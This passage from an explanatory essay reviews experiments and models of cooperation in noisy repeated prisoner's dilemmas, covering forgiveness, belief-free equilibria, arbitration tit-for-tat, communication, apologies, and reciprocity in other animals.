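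| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |

Students forgave bad signals less often when those signals were less reliable, but their partners were also defecting more. Given the overall cooperation rates, a bad signal was false about 38% of the time in the first group and 39% in the second, so students in both groups had about equally good reason to suspect a defection. Good signals were correct 98% of the time in the first group but only 78% in the second, which may be why students in the second group found good signals less reassuring.

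The error rate alone is a poor guide to how much people will cooperate. With 10% of private signals wrong, participants cooperated 46% of the time in New York and 84.5% of the time in Tokyo. In Tokyo, the benefit of cooperating was 5.5 times the cost, compared with 3.8 times in New York, and games lasted three times as long on average. Both differences make a cooperative relationship more worth protecting. The participants and procedures differed too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed.

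### When both players see the accident

In other experiments, noise changes the move itself. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants at Harvard play games that lasted eight rounds on average. In most treatments, a computer reversed one move in eight. The player who made the move learned of the reversal, while the partner saw only the resulting move. These were therefore implementation errors, and both players had the same record of moves.

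Cooperating always cost 2 units, and the benefit to the partner was 3, 4, 5 or 8. The next table covers the last four games of each session. "First defection excused" is the share of players who cooperated again after the first defection by a partner with whom they had always cooperated. "Returned after punishing" is the share who cooperated in the round right after punishing a partner.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Moves reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | First defection excused | Returned after punishing |
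|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 12.5% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(The paper gives both figures for the first defection when the ratio is 1.5.)

Constant defection is the only equilibrium at a ratio of 1.5. At ratios high enough for a cooperative equilibrium to exist, about two thirds of players excused a first defection. Many said afterwards that they had assumed it was an accident. The same reasoning makes a player with private signals want to ignore a bad signal. But once people had started punishing, they were much less willing to return to cooperation.

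When the computer reversed one move in 16, players cooperated about as much as they did without errors, because they were far more lenient. When it reversed one in eight, cooperation fell to 59%, and players were, if anything, slightly less lenient than at one in 16. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

Leniency also increased expected earnings. When the benefit was four times the cost, Fudenberg and colleagues calculated what each strategy would earn per game against the mix of strategies people actually used. Tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.7 units, tit-for-tat 29.0, win-stay-lose-shift 25.4 and constant defection 21.0. Partners can exploit tit-for-two-tats, but against this mix, defecting once at the start and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned only 0.2% more than tit-for-two-tats itself, and there was no sign that anyone did so.

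Even so, an estimated 23% of players in that treatment always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players never found out how much they were losing. Someone who expects everyone else to defect has no reason to try cooperating, and when moves are noisy, a partner's occasional cooperation is easy to dismiss as an accident. Generosity doesn't seem to explain who was lenient. Participants also decided how much money to give a stranger, and those who gave more were no more likely to excuse a defection.

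Almost nobody used win-stay-lose-shift. With one move in eight reversed, Fudenberg and colleagues found no evidence of it at any of the four ratios, even though it was an equilibrium at the highest. Aoyagi and colleagues didn't find it in significant numbers in any of their three groups either. The strategy requires players to cooperate after both have defected, which Fudenberg and colleagues expected people to find counterintuitive. They also question the apparent support for it in an earlier experiment by Wedekind and Milinski, because students in that experiment rarely cooperated after mutual defection, which looks more like a form of grim trigger. If so, most people get little practical use from the two-round recovery that makes win-stay-lose-shift attractive in theory.

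Bob doesn't have to guess what Alice meant to do if he can see her intention as well as her move. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber tested this in *It's the Thought That Counts* (2015), where a player's move could still go wrong but the partner also saw the intended move. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, most participants ignored accidental outcomes when they knew the intention, and cooperation was similar to that in the study's group that saw true moves. Because the players agreed about both the moves and the intentions, the experiment shows how people play once the uncertainty is gone.

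### One extra coin

Van Lange and colleagues tested generosity directly by controlling the partner's moves. Each participant played 53 rounds against a computer program presented as another person. Both sides started each round with ten coins and chose how many to give away. A coin was worth half a guilder to its owner and a whole guilder to the other side. The program returned either the number of coins it had received in the previous round or one more. The analysis included 184 participants.

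In the noisy conditions, the computer removed two coins from a gift in eight of the 53 rounds. Only the giver knew about the loss, so these were implementation errors, as in the Harvard experiment. The table shows the average number of coins that participants meant to give.

| Whose gifts lost coins | Partner returned the same number | Partner returned one more |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 7.6 | 6.8 |
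| Both players' | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Only the participant's | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Only the partner's | 4.6 | 6.3 |

Noise reduced giving by two to three coins when the partner reciprocated exactly, but had no significant effect when the partner added a coin. Part of the reason is that if both sides always matched the last gift, an accidental loss of two coins would lower their gifts permanently, and each new accident would lower them further. A partner who adds one coin per round can make up the loss in two rounds. Without noise, the extra coin made no significant difference.

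Noise also made participants think less of a partner who reciprocated exactly, lowering the average rating of how kind and generous the partner seemed from 5.0 to between 3.8 and 4.4. Ratings fell even when only the participant's own gifts lost coins, so the participant knew why the partner was giving less. When the partner added a coin, ratings stayed above 5.

The experiment has some limits as evidence about generosity between people. Participants played against a program, whereas a human opponent might lose patience or take advantage of them, so a generous player would have to worry more about exploitation. The money was also hypothetical, although participants believed that higher earnings would improve their chances of winning a book voucher.

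### Do people wait or forgive at random?

A player who excuses a defection might be waiting for a second one before punishing, as in tit-for-two-tats, or forgiving some defections at random, as in generous tit-for-tat. Random forgiveness is harder to exploit.

Fudenberg and colleagues favour the first explanation. In their noisy games, a partner's move two rounds ago helped to predict what a player did next, even after they allowed for the last round's moves and how cooperative the player generally was. But their main list of candidate strategies contained no random ones, and they found in simulations that without these, their method would misclassify generous tit-for-tat as tit-for-three-tats. When they added random strategies as a check, most of the leniency still seemed to come from longer memory.

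Kayaba and colleagues considered many more random strategies, including 45 versions of a rule that cooperates with one probability after a good signal and with the same or a lower probability after a bad one. Versions that responded to the last signal accounted for an estimated 53% of players when 10% of signals were wrong and 59% when 30% were. Lenient strategies with longer memories accounted for 38% and 21%. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant at the lower error rate and was only marginally significant at the higher one. The most common single strategy at the lower error rate, with 16% of players, was both lenient and random. It waited for two bad signals in a row and then punished only half the time.

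The experiments differ in payoffs, game length and what players saw, so both groups of researchers could be right about their own participants. The estimates also depend on which strategies the researchers included. It is safer to conclude that many people leave some apparent defections unpunished than to say exactly how they decide which ones.

People didn't look further back when each signal was less informative, although they might be expected to if they use poorer signals sensibly. In Tokyo, the share of long-memory strategies fell from 38% to 21% as signals got worse, but these estimates are imprecise. Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated fewer lenient strategies when one move in eight went wrong than when one in 16 did.

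### Do people forgive as much as incentives allow?

In the simplest belief-free equilibrium, a player cooperates more often after a good signal than after a bad one, and the gap is just large enough to make her partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If the gap were smaller, the partner would do better by defecting, and if it were larger, the player would be punishing more than she needs to.

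The next table compares the required gap with the average gap across individual players. The fourth column, calculated with the formula for generous tit-for-tat, gives the long-run cooperation rate if both players always cooperated after a good signal and forgave bad signals as often as the equilibrium allows.

| Experiment | Required gap | Observed gap | Most cooperative equilibrium of this kind | Observed cooperation |
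|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyagi and colleagues, true moves | 0.29 | 0.35 | 100% | 46% |
| Aoyagi and colleagues, both signals, 10% wrong | 0.37 | 0.25 | 95% | 58% |
| Aoyagi and colleagues, private signals, 10% wrong | 0.37 | 0.30 | 95% | 46% |
| Kayaba and colleagues, private signals, 10% wrong | 0.24 | 0.30 | 97% | 85% |
| Kayaba and colleagues, private signals, 30% wrong | 0.47 | 0.25 | 83% | 60% |

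People retaliated somewhat more when their information was better, whereas this equilibrium requires them to retaliate less. They retaliated slightly more than necessary when they saw true moves in New York or the better signals in Tokyo, and too little in the other three cases. With the better signals in Tokyo, they could have forgiven more without giving their partners a reason to defect. With the poorer signals there, they forgave so much that a purely selfish partner would have gained by defecting.

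The effect on incentives was large. In Tokyo, students gave up 10 points by cooperating. With a partner who reacted only to the last signal and showed the average gap, they would gain about 12.6 points in the next round when 10% of signals were wrong, but only 5.3 when 30% were. In New York, where signals were private, they would give up 8 points and gain about 6.5. These figures leave out any later reaction to the same signal, so they understate the gain from cooperating with a partner who reacts over several rounds. Kayaba and colleagues checked whether long punishments could explain the weak retaliation in Tokyo, but few students used them.

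Individual students also varied a lot around these averages. Only 13% of the Tokyo students with better signals, and 5% of those with poorer ones, used a strategy with about the required gap. Among the students with poorer signals, 64% responded too weakly and 9% too strongly, compared with 20% and 29% of those with better signals. Pooling everyone's moves instead of averaging over individuals exaggerates how much people respond. Habitual cooperators tend to see more good signals, so part of the pooled difference between moves after good and bad signals reflects who saw which signal.

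Too much retaliation can't be the main reason cooperation fell short of the figures in the fourth column. In New York, players with private signals had a smaller gap than the equilibrium requires, but an estimated 27% of them always defected. In Tokyo, students with the poorer signals often defected even after a good one. Forgiving more bad signals would not have solved either problem.

Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that people react more strongly when a partner's intention is clear, and have less reason to be angry at a defection that might be an error. Kayaba and colleagues similarly suspect that people retaliate not only to maximise their own payoff. Players may also have needed more time to learn. The Tokyo students played only five games each, and a student whose signals were wrong 30% of the time would have had trouble noticing that defecting earned more. An estimated 88% of them were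 still using broadly cooperative strategies in the last three games.

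## Can conversation or a third party settle what happened?

Most of the players described so far have had only their own records to go on, but people who disagree about a favour can also talk it over or ask somebody who was there. The answer can help even if it's wrong. Alice and Bob keep retaliating because each believes the other should make the next concession. If both accept a public statement about who defected, they agree about whose turn it is to concede, and they can resume cooperation once that player has done so.

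### Arbitration tit-for-tat

Boyd and Mathew turned this idea into a strategy called arbitration tit-for-tat. They assume that the players belong to a community whose members follow one another's affairs, so a third party can judge what happened with some accuracy, a. The errors in their model are unknowing defections, which the partner sees correctly, and ε is the chance that an attempt to cooperate ends in one. Everybody starts in good standing. As in contrite tit-for-tat, a player defects only when her own standing is good and her partner's is bad, and she can regain good standing by cooperating. The new rules deal with disputes:

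- A player who sees a defection that breaks the rules asks the arbitrator whether it happened.
- If the arbitrator confirms it, the defector falls into bad standing.
- If not, the player who complained falls into bad standing, even if she cooperated in that round.

Suppose Alice unknowingly defects in round 1 and Bob complains. The table follows the game after a correct verdict and after a wrong one.

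| Round | Correct verdict: moves (Alice, Bob) | Wrong verdict: moves (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (unknowing), C | D (unknowing), C |
| Standing after the verdict | Alice bad, Bob good | Alice good, Bob bad |
| 2 | C, D | D, C |
| 3 | C, C | C, C |

After a correct verdict, Alice still believes that she cooperated, but she accepts Bob's retaliation because she knows she is now in bad standing. After a wrong verdict, Bob must accept a second defection even though he was right about the first. Cooperation returns in round 3 either way. Over the first two rounds, each player gets a payoff of 2 if the verdict is correct. If it is wrong, Alice gets 6 and Bob gets −2. The total is 4 in both cases, so a wrong verdict shifts the loss to Bob without changing its size.

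If both players always follow the rules, the arbitrator's accuracy hardly affects how much they cooperate. At ε = 10%, solving the Markov chain for these rules gives a long-run cooperation rate of 82.3% when the arbitrator tosses a coin and 82.5% when the arbitrator is always right.

### Why a coin toss isn't good enough

Accuracy matters because players might not follow the rules. Suppose errors are rare and Bob has just seen Alice defect. If he overlooks it, both cooperate in the next round and he earns b − c. If he complains and the arbitrator agrees, he defects while Alice cooperates, so he earns c more than that. If the arbitrator disagrees, he cooperates while Alice defects, so he earns b less. Complaining therefore pays if ac > (1 − a)b, or

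a > b/(b + c).

This is the limit that Boyd and Mathew report for rare errors, and it equals 0.75 at the standard payoffs. Since b is larger than c, the limit is always above one half. With a coin toss at the standard payoffs, Bob would gain 1 half of the time and lose 3 the other half, so he would rather not complain, and without complaints players don't have to worry about being caught.

The arbitrator also has to deter Alice from defecting on purpose. When errors are rare, an accuracy slightly above one half is enough, because even a random verdict would almost deter her. It would lower her payoff in the next round by 1 on average, a loss of 0.95 after discounting at δ = 0.95, and she gains 1 by defecting. When errors are common, the required accuracy rises to about 0.8, because partners who mean to cooperate often fail to and Alice has less future cooperation to lose. Boyd and Mathew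 find that an arbitrator who is right 90% of the time can still deter her even if half of all attempts to cooperate fail.

Bob's limit, by contrast, falls as errors become more common. The arbitrator can therefore be less accurate at intermediate error rates than at either extreme, though still more accurate than a coin flip.

Arbitrators may charge a fee. If the player who complains pays a fee k, Bob's limit in the comparison above becomes a > (b + k/δ)/(b + c) when errors are rare. A fee of 0.1 raises the required accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.78, but a fee of 0.5 raises it to 0.88. Boyd and Mathew likewise find that a fee of half the cost of cooperating requires an accuracy close to 90%.

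They also consider biased arbitrators, who are more likely to excuse accidental defections by "central" members of the community than by "peripheral" members. The peripheral members earn less as a result, but under a wide range of conditions they still do better by cooperating with a central partner than by having no partner. They even prefer a central partner to a peripheral one if the central partner has modestly more to offer.

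### When the complaint itself is mistaken

In Boyd and Mathew's model, a player who sees a defection is always right about it, whereas in most of the earlier examples the observer made the mistake. Suppose Alice cooperates, but Bob thinks she defected and complains. A correct verdict puts Bob in bad standing, so he has to accept a defection from Alice for a complaint he made in good faith. Cooperation still resumes after one bad round whatever the verdict, but this penalty may discourage Bob from complaining.

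A player gains by complaining only if the arbitrator is at least 75% likely to uphold the complaint. With an arbitrator who is always right, at least three quarters of apparent defections must therefore be real for complaining to be worthwhile. With one who is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 81%. If both players always mean to cooperate and the only errors are observers' misreadings, no apparent defection is real, so Bob does better to ignore what he saw. Grim trigger with private signals failed for the same reason. Boyd and Mathew do not report this calculation, which is based on their rules, but it suggests that their strategy suits unknowing defections much better than misreadings by the observer.

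Boyd and Mathew also consider a milder rule, in which players use tit-for-tat but ask the arbitrator about every apparent defection and believe the answer, without considering standing. If Bob misread Alice's move, a correct verdict would end the matter with no loss to anyone. But the rule fails when Alice has unknowingly defected. A correct verdict then leads Bob to retaliate. Alice asks about his defection, learns that it was real and retaliates in turn. Only a wrong verdict or another error can stop the retaliation.

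The arbitrator could also rule on whether a defection was an accident. *IPDToolkit* (Ross, Fikes and colleagues, 2024) presents software for simulating games in which a computer turns some intended cooperation into apparent defections. An arbitrator judges whether the computer caused a defection, so players can excuse accidents and punish only deliberate defections. The arbitrator can mistakenly blame a player for an accident or excuse a deliberate defection, and the software sets a separate rate for each error. In one example, a player who uses tit-for-tat with arbitration returns to cooperation with a plain tit-for-tat partner only when the arbitrator recognises the accident. Two players who both use tit-for-tat with arbitration recover within one round, whatever the ruling.

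Players can also combine arbitration with patience. The code file *R/TF2TA.R* (2024) defines a version of tit-for-two-tats in which a player defects only after two defections in a row that the arbitrator has not excused.

### Is arbitration better than forgiveness?

The next table compares long-run cooperation rates for two players who use the same strategy and unknowingly defect at the rate shown. The arbitrator is right 80% of the time. The generous tit-for-tat players forgive as often as they can without making it profitable to defect against them at δ = 0.95.

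| Unknowing defections ε | Arbitration tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.962 |
| 10% | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.712 |
| 30% | 0.563 | 0.538 | 0.431 |

These rates are calculations from the rules. They are lower than those for misreadings because each error here is itself a real defection.

Arbitration does better than win-stay-lose-shift across the whole range of error rates. Generous tit-for-tat does slightly better than arbitration as long as fewer than about a quarter of attempts to cooperate fail. A generous player sometimes cooperates after a defection, whereas under arbitration tit-for-tat, every error leads to at least one more defection.

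The main advantage of arbitration is stability. Unconditional cooperators can invade generous tit-for-tat and open the way for defectors. But if the arbitrator is accurate enough, unconditional cooperators do worse than arbitration tit-for-tat players, because they never complain and so never receive the concession that a justified complaint usually brings.

Boyd and Mathew compared arbitration tit-for-tat with seven other strategies, including cheating only occasionally and tolerating every defection. They also used a computer to search for the memory-1 strategy that would do best against it. Once arbitration tit-for-tat was common, it could resist all of these strategies if the arbitrator was accurate enough.

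Arbitration tit-for-tat players can spread among defectors only once they make up a certain share of the population, and that threshold depends heavily on the arbitrator's accuracy. Among users of generous tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, the threshold depends mainly on the error rate. When errors are rare, arbitration tit-for-tat players must make up a modest share of the population before they can spread, but when errors are frequent, they can sometimes spread from a single newcomer.

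Boyd and Mathew could not test every possible strategy, because players may respond to what they intended, what happened and what the arbitrator ruled. They acknowledge that a more complex strategy that uses arbitration differently might still invade. They also assume that members of a community watch one another, so the model doesn't explain why a third party would make the effort to do so.

### Arbitration in an experiment

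In *Third-party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation when perception errors are common*, Lenfesty, Mathew and colleagues (2024) tested arbitration with real players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors, where the players moved one after the other. They looked at whether an accurate arbitrator would reduce misunderstandings, and whether even an inaccurate one would help the players agree about how to behave after an error.

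The players who earned the most on average used arbitration and followed forgiving strategies. This combination reduced the damage that errors did to reciprocity and increased cooperation.

Arbitration tit-for-tat requires the victim to defect once after a guilty verdict, so it leaves no room for forgiveness. Forgiveness may have helped in the experiment because real partners don't always accept a verdict. A partner who still believes she cooperated may see the punishment as an unprovoked attack and retaliate, which the player can avoid by forgiving her.

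There are two reasons to be careful with the result. First, players with cooperative partners would have earned more and found it easier to forgive, so high earnings among forgiving players don't prove that forgiveness caused them. Second, a player's strategy is hard to work out from her moves. Ross and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the experiment, warn that statistical methods tend to classify a player as generous when her actual strategy is missing from the list of candidates. In a short game, a generous player who happened not to forgive a rare defection may also look like a plain tit-for-tat player. Ross and colleagues recommend longer games, more partners per player and interviews about how people were playing.

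### Messages between the players

Without a third party, two players can still create a shared record by telling each other what they saw. Both players know what was reported, so they can base their next moves on the reports even if some are wrong. The hard part is giving the players a reason to tell the truth.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that whenever he reports a defection, she will cooperate in the next round while he defects. Bob then earns 3 in that round if he complains and 2 if he doesn't, so he will complain regardless of what he saw. If they agree instead that both will defect for a round after a complaint, he earns 0 in that round by complaining, so he will keep quiet about real defections.

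Mixing the two agreements removes both temptations. After a complaint, they use a public lottery. With probability two thirds, Bob defects while Alice cooperates, and with probability one third, both defect. Bob averages 2, the same as if he had reported nothing, so he loses nothing by being honest. Alice averages −2/3 instead of 2, which is enough to deter her from defecting if Bob usually reads her moves correctly. They would also need a further penalty in case she refused the punishment. Like the players in a belief-free equilibrium, Bob is indifferent, so he has no positive reason to tell the truth.

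Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have observed, and used them to prove folk theorems. Their main example is secret price-cutting in a cartel, and the result supports the conventional view that communication makes collusion easier. Aoyagi (2005) notes that players in this kind of model announce their signals publicly and simultaneously, so neither can adjust a report to fit the other's. He also mentions antitrust cases against trade associations, where representatives of rival companies met to exchange information.

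Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, found that players can deter defection with less loss of cooperation by delaying their reports. Suppose Bob misreads 5% of Alice's moves, and she loses some future cooperation whenever he reports a bad signal. By defecting, she gains 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal from 5% to 95%, so the penalty must be at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, to deter her. If she always cooperates, his errors still trigger the penalty in 5% of rounds, and she loses an average of 0.056 per round.

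Now suppose Bob reports only after every second round, and Alice is penalized only if both signals were bad. Defecting once raises the chance of this from 0.25% to 4.75%. The penalty must therefore be about 22, but if she cooperates she incurs it only once in 400 pairs of rounds. Ignoring discounting, the average loss is 0.056 per pair, half as much per round as before. Bob has to keep quiet after the first round, because if Alice learned that his first signal was good, she could defect in the second without risking the penalty. The players must also be patient, since nobody can lose 22 in future cooperation unless the relationship is worth at least that much to them.

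Compte proves a folk theorem for games with three or more players, in which players punish by returning to an equilibrium of the single-round game. He also shows that the players in two-player games can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

Players may also send their reports to a mediator. *Perfect communication equilibria in repeated games with imperfect monitoring* proves a folk theorem for games with private monitoring in which a mediator exchanges messages with the players. This mediator can coordinate the players without seeing any of their moves. Boyd and Mathew's arbitrator, by contrast, must know something about what happened, so it can count a baseless complaint against the player who made it.

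Experiments suggest that people are more honest than these theories require. Arechar, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2017), in *I'm Just a Soul Whose Intentions Are Good*, ran repeated games in which moves sometimes went wrong, and let players announce which move they had intended. Most players told the truth, although lying carried no penalty. The messages increased cooperation when the benefits of cooperating were high, but reduced it when those benefits were lower. Tazelaar, Van Lange and Ouwerkerk (2004), in *How to Cope With "Noise" in Social Dilemmas*, also found that communication reduced the harm from noise.

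In both experiments, noise made what happened differ from what a player intended, so the results concern slips. A message can clear up a slip by telling the partner the one fact he is missing, that the defection was an accident. If Bob instead misreads Alice's cooperation as defection, she will say that she cooperated, and he has to decide whether to believe her or what he thinks he saw.

The review *The social brain* suggests that deliberate signalling, in which both sides know they are exchanging signals, plays a critical part in restoring cooperation after trust has broken down. This fits the theory, since a message can coordinate two players only if each knows that the other has received it.

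### Can an apology help if neither side thinks it did wrong?

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) simulated populations of 100 players who could agree before a repeated game to cooperate in every round. If a player defected, the agreement ended and she had to compensate her partner. Players sometimes made the wrong move by accident. Without apologies, the most successful players usually kept to the agreement until either player broke it, then defected for the rest of the game.

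Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player who had defected save the agreement by paying her partner an amount γ as an apology. If γ was less than the cost of cooperating, c, players could defect in every round, apologise each time and keep the difference, so cooperation fell. If γ was greater than c, the most successful players apologised for their accidental defections and forgave partners who did the same. Cooperation then rose substantially, even when players made mistakes in about 10% of their moves.

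Apologies worked best when they cost more than cooperating but less than the compensation for ending the agreement. If they cost too much, revenge prevailed again. When players could set their own terms, those who demanded a larger apology than they would offer always did badly.

In these simulations, a player who defects by accident knows she has defected, but after a misreading, Alice believes she has nothing to apologise for. She might still pay to end the dispute. If she and Bob both play tit-for-tat, each loses 1 per round to alternating retaliation. At δ = 0.95, the game has 20 rounds left on average, so she would willingly pay 1.5 to stop it.

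But if Bob knew that Alice would pay him 1.5 whenever he accused her, he could invent a grievance and collect the money whenever he liked. To discourage defection, an apology has to cost more than cooperating, but when the accuser receives the money, the payment also makes false accusations profitable. An accurate arbitrator could reject the false ones. Alice could also apologise by giving up something without benefiting Bob.

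The longer the retaliation lasts, the more each side has to apologise for. After a few rounds, Alice and Bob have both defected and both know it, so each could apologise for retaliating without admitting to having started it. They may still hesitate to go first. Chicago Booth's *What prevents us from saying sorry* describes an experiment on disagreements in which both sides were to blame. Participants expected to feel worse if they apologised and received no apology in return, and they were much more willing to go first if they thought the other person was very likely to apologise too. A go-between could help by getting both sides to agree in advance to apologise.

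### Does this explain why reciprocity is rare in other animals?

Many social animals recognise one another, meet repeatedly and seem able to adjust their behaviour to what another animal did. Yet Boyd and Mathew consider the evidence for reciprocity within other vertebrate species sparse and contentious. They suggest that misperceptions may be common in these species and that the animals have no way to resolve them. Apes and monkeys sometimes intervene in others' fights, but they don't tell potential partners what happened. Arizona State University's *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* (2021) presents third-party adjudication as a new explanation for why reciprocity is important in human cooperation and rare in other animals.

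There is good evidence that people use third parties in this way. Boyd and Mathew cite the Ju/'hoansi foragers of Botswana, who discuss food-sharing conflicts as a group until they reach a consensus. They also cite a study of verbal conflicts within families, in which other family members intervened in 38% of episodes.

IAST's *How do third parties help maintain cooperation?* summarises research by Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield on more than 400 offences among the Mentawai, horticulturalists in Indonesia. Singh and Garfield found no evidence that third parties punished offenders. After most offences, the offender's clan paid the victim's clan, and if an offender refused to pay, any punishment came from the victim. But people often called in mediators, especially for conflicts between clans, and about 75% of the non-governmental mediators were third parties.

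This resembles arbitration tit-for-tat, where the third party only judges and the victim carries out any punishment. The match isn't exact, because the offences included theft and adultery, which aren't necessarily failures to return a favour, and because a mediator can negotiate a payment without deciding whose account is true.

The argument about other animals is weaker. It depends on how often they misperceive one another's help, which nobody has measured. Players using generous tit-for-tat can also cooperate about 85% of the time without an arbitrator when one attempt in ten fails. Boyd and Mathew's explanation therefore works only if errors among animals are much more frequent than that, or if forgiving strategies are too unstable to last.

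Other explanations don't involve misperception. To reciprocate, an animal has to remember who helped it and give up something now for a return that may come much later, and many species may lack the memory or the patience. Reciprocity may also be hard to start, because helping those who return favours benefits an animal only if some others already return them. Animals may also cooperate for reasons that make reciprocity unnecessary. An animal that helps a relative benefits its own genes, one that joins in driving off a predator protects itself, and one that gives up some of its meat may want others to stop harassing it.

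Some animals may also cope with accidents better than the argument suggests. Scimex's *Chimpanzees can be forgiving when wronged if they know it was unintentional* reports two studies in which chimpanzees traded a tool for food and got the less appetising of two options. They were less likely to react badly if they could see that the experimenter physically couldn't reach the better food. A chimpanzee with this ability could excuse a partner's mistake when it saw that the mistake was an accident. The ability wouldn't help if the chimpanzee misread a cooperative move as a defection, because it wouldn't have seen any accident to excuse.

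These explanations could all be partly true. Boyd and Mathew's explanation would gain support if animals reciprocated more when help is easy to see and value, as when one animal hands another food, than when it is ambiguous. If memory or patience is the main obstacle, the delay before the favour is returned should matter more than how clear the favour was.
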